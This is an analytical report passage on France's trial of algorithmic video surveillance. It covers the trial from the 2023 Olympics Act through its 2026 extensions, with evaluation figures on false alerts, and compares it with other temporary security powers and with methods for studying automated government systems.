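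Article 10 of the Act of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games, allowed software to analyse live images from security cameras and drones until 31 March 2025. It covered sporting, cultural and recreational events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The software alerted an officer when it detected one of eight things:

- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area;
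- movement in the wrong direction;
- an overly dense crowd;
- a sudden crowd movement;
- an abandoned object;
- a firearm;
- a fire;
- a person on the ground after a fall.

The government, not Parliament, drew up this list. OLN (2023), a coalition of French civil liberties groups, complained that neither the Act nor the debates had defined the events precisely. The government would do so later by decree, after a non-binding opinion from the CNIL. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the article with reservations of interpretation, which make a provision valid only if the authorities apply it as the ruling requires.

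The Act also created an evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation, whose report *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers the Paris police, the rail company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. RATP's figures for the Olympic Games show why counting correct alerts is not enough.

| What the software looked for | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts useful to staff |
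|---|---|---|---|
| People in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Dense crowds | 305 | 41 | 1 |

Staff found 14 of the 2,085 alerts useful. Most of the others were correct but unimportant, such as a person who had briefly stepped over a line. At SNCF stations during the Games, the software reported 270 abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false alarms and 81 were cleaning equipment, which left 21 that mattered. It sometimes identified homeless people who were sitting still as luggage. Fire detection reacted to car headlights and illuminated signs, and in Cannes the software once identified the pavement as a person lying on the ground.

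Some results were better. During the Paralympics, the Paris police counted 431 detections, and the command room acted on 55 of them. The software worked well at detecting people entering a forbidden area when the camera was low and the light was good. Cannes had 37,194 alarms during its film festival, none of which needed an officer on the spot, but it improved its settings in later tests.

The committee had trouble measuring what the software missed, because nobody recorded all the events it should have detected. Some operators had also set high thresholds to avoid bothering their staff. RATP received no alerts about crowd movements during the Games, which could mean that no such movements occurred or that the threshold was too high. The Paris police produced no statistics for the Olympic period.

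Thirteen members of the committee, including four members of parliament, sat as independents. Ten others represented the services that used the software or had an interest in it. One of these was Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, who later became interior minister and in 2026 took a longer and wider trial through Parliament. His presence does not seem to have softened the figures, but it makes the committee less independent than the word "evaluation" suggests.

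The committee concluded that extremely few interventions were due to the software alone. It found no breach of the constitution, EU law or the trial's own rules, but warned that people might get used to the technology. It declined to recommend whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent, because it regarded this as a political choice.

### Three end dates in just over three years

The report came out in January 2025, about two months before the power was due to expire. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed extending it to 31 December 2027, and Parliament put the extension into a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025, more than three weeks after the trial had ended, the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025).

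The power therefore lapsed for almost a year, which the expiry clause in Article 154 had not achieved. But it lapsed because the extension was in the wrong bill. The judges did not rule on whether the software worked, and Parliament had already voted to extend the power.

According to the Sénat summary of the report *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, a Senate inquiry had meanwhile found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards giving the trial more time. An Act of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games then revived the trial until 31 December 2027. The deputy reporting on the bill told an Assemblée nationale committee that the first trial had been too rushed, and noted that the new dates did not cover the 2030 Games.

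The government sought a further extension without waiting for results from the second trial. Senators debated it on 20 May, two months after that Act (Sénat, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates*, 2026). In June the law committee of the Assemblée nationale deleted the proposal. One of the amendments it adopted, *Amendement n°CL513* by K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), cited the false alarms over luggage and called the first evaluation very mixed. Another, *Amendement n°CL318* by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, said it was fairly obvious that the software was ineffective.

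In July the full house restored the article at the government's request. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026) moved the end date to 31 December 2030 and the evaluation deadline from 2027 to 2030. It also extended the trial beyond sporting, cultural and recreational events to other events, such as international summits, and to buildings and public places listed by the interior minister. The house rejected *Sous-amendement n°1091* (Vicot, Allemand and colleagues, 2026), which would have kept the 2027 date.

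The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 50 of the final text allows surveillance of a listed place for up to three months at a time, renewable as long as the threat persists, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The campaign group points out that the list could include places in any French town. It also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue, which nobody had settled by September.

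The government argued that it would learn more from tests in more varied and more frequent situations. This is fair, because the committee had said that a short trial around an exceptional event could not support general conclusions. But the same reasoning would justify almost any extension. The government could treat weak results as a reason to test for longer, as happened with Article 154, and good results as a reason to make the system permanent.

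A law can avoid this by stating in advance which results would end the trial. If the 2023 Act had required operators to drop any use in which more than half of the alerts were false, detection of abandoned objects would have ended at both SNCF, where 62% were false during the Games, and RATP, where 78% were. Detection in forbidden areas would have continued. An independent body would need to count the false alerts, because operators could otherwise meet the limit by raising their thresholds, which would remove real alerts along with false ones.

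The trial also allows a comparison with the same technology outside the law. French towns had used such software before 2023 on doubtful legal grounds, and the committee found that some local authorities and private companies still did so outside the trial. Many shops also use software that looks for suspicious movements, although La Quadrature du Net says that both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have declared it illegal. An Assemblée nationale report on a bill to legalise it sets out similar safeguards. The committee evaluated only the systems in the trial, so the public has detailed counts of false alarms for the authorised cameras but not for the other systems. Here, legislation clearly affected what outsiders know, but not whether the cameras stayed in use.

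### Reassessment or routine renewal

Other French security powers have followed a similar course. Since 2015, Article L. 851-3 of the internal security code has let the intelligence services run algorithms over communications data to detect terrorist threats. The power began as a trial due to end in 2018, and Parliament extended it twice. Daubresse (2020) described the second extension as welcome in a report for the Senate's law committee, *Projet de loi relatif à la prorogation des chapitres VI à X*. Parliament made the power permanent in July 2021.

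The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), its opinion on the bill that later extended the video trial, drew attention to a growing number of police measures that restrict freedoms. Governments first justify these measures by exceptional circumstances, terrorism or very serious crime, then make them permanent or extend them in stages to other threats. The Conseil d'État proposed reviewing all these measures together, because legislators who renew them one at a time cannot easily judge their combined effect. Its remarks applied to the whole bill and did not single out the cameras.

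Legislatures do not always renew temporary powers. In the United States, section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand business records, and Congress extended it several times. The public did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the records of millions of Americans' phone calls until Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed this in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in March 2020 it let the section lapse. The deadline had little effect while the collection was secret, but once critics knew about it, the deadline gave them a date by which Congress had to act.

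These examples suggest that an expiry clause usually produces information and a vote, and only occasionally ends the power. They all concern security or tax powers, and members of parliament may fear being blamed for an attack or lost revenue if they let one lapse. A benefits algorithm might have fewer defenders. But an agency that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand could tell parliament that payments would stop without the algorithm.

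### What legislators can examine

Members of parliament rarely examined how a system worked before they authorised it. The Dutch and Danish parliaments approved data matching without seeing the models that would use the data, and French deputies approved video software without deciding what it should detect.

Members of parliament did much better when someone else had turned the technical questions into plain findings. The CNIL's opinion on Article 154 gave deputies a list of faults to correct, and they corrected most of them. The video committee's findings let deputies argue in 2026 about headlights and homeless people without needing to understand machine learning. The Senate had insisted that the committee include members of parliament. In April 2024, before the Games, two senators reported on the trial and warned that the evaluation must not become a formality.

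Better information did not determine the vote, though. In the summer of 2026, the law committee and the full house reached opposite conclusions from the same report within weeks. Supporters could cite the favourable opinions of the police and transport staff who had used the software and the committee's finding that the trial respected civil liberties, while opponents could cite the number of useful alerts. A parliament that understands a system may still want it, so an independent evaluation is better at exposing faults than at stopping a system that a majority supports.

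### Few cases, and mostly contested ones

Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of the route from five other explanations, particularly when those explanations overlap. For example, countries where courts can set aside an Act also tend to have strong data protection authorities. The times to correction are also not fully comparable. The aged care tool has been in use for only 13 months, so its record could still turn out better or worse than Robodebt's. CFVR has no proven fault partly because nobody outside the tax administration has been able to test it.

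A larger problem is that reported scandals don't show how often each route fails. Suppose a country runs 200 administrative systems and 20 legislated ones, and two of each go badly wrong. Newspapers would report two scandals from each route, although the legislated systems would have failed ten times as often. With different totals, the administrative route could look safer than it is. The real totals are unknown, because agencies don't have to announce most of what they automate.

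Systems that work without attracting attention are missing from both groups, and probably more often from the administrative one, where no public text records them. The administrative systems in the table are therefore probably more harmful than typical administrative systems.

A sounder comparison would sample from lists of automated systems instead of starting from scandals. Finnish agencies publish a deployment decision for every program that decides cases on its own, so researchers could draw 50 at random and count the corrections, complaints and faults. For systems adopted by administrative decision, they could draw from the register of about 300 automated tools that a Canadian researcher published in 2024. The two countries would still differ in their courts and civil services, and neither list would include systems that agencies had kept secret.
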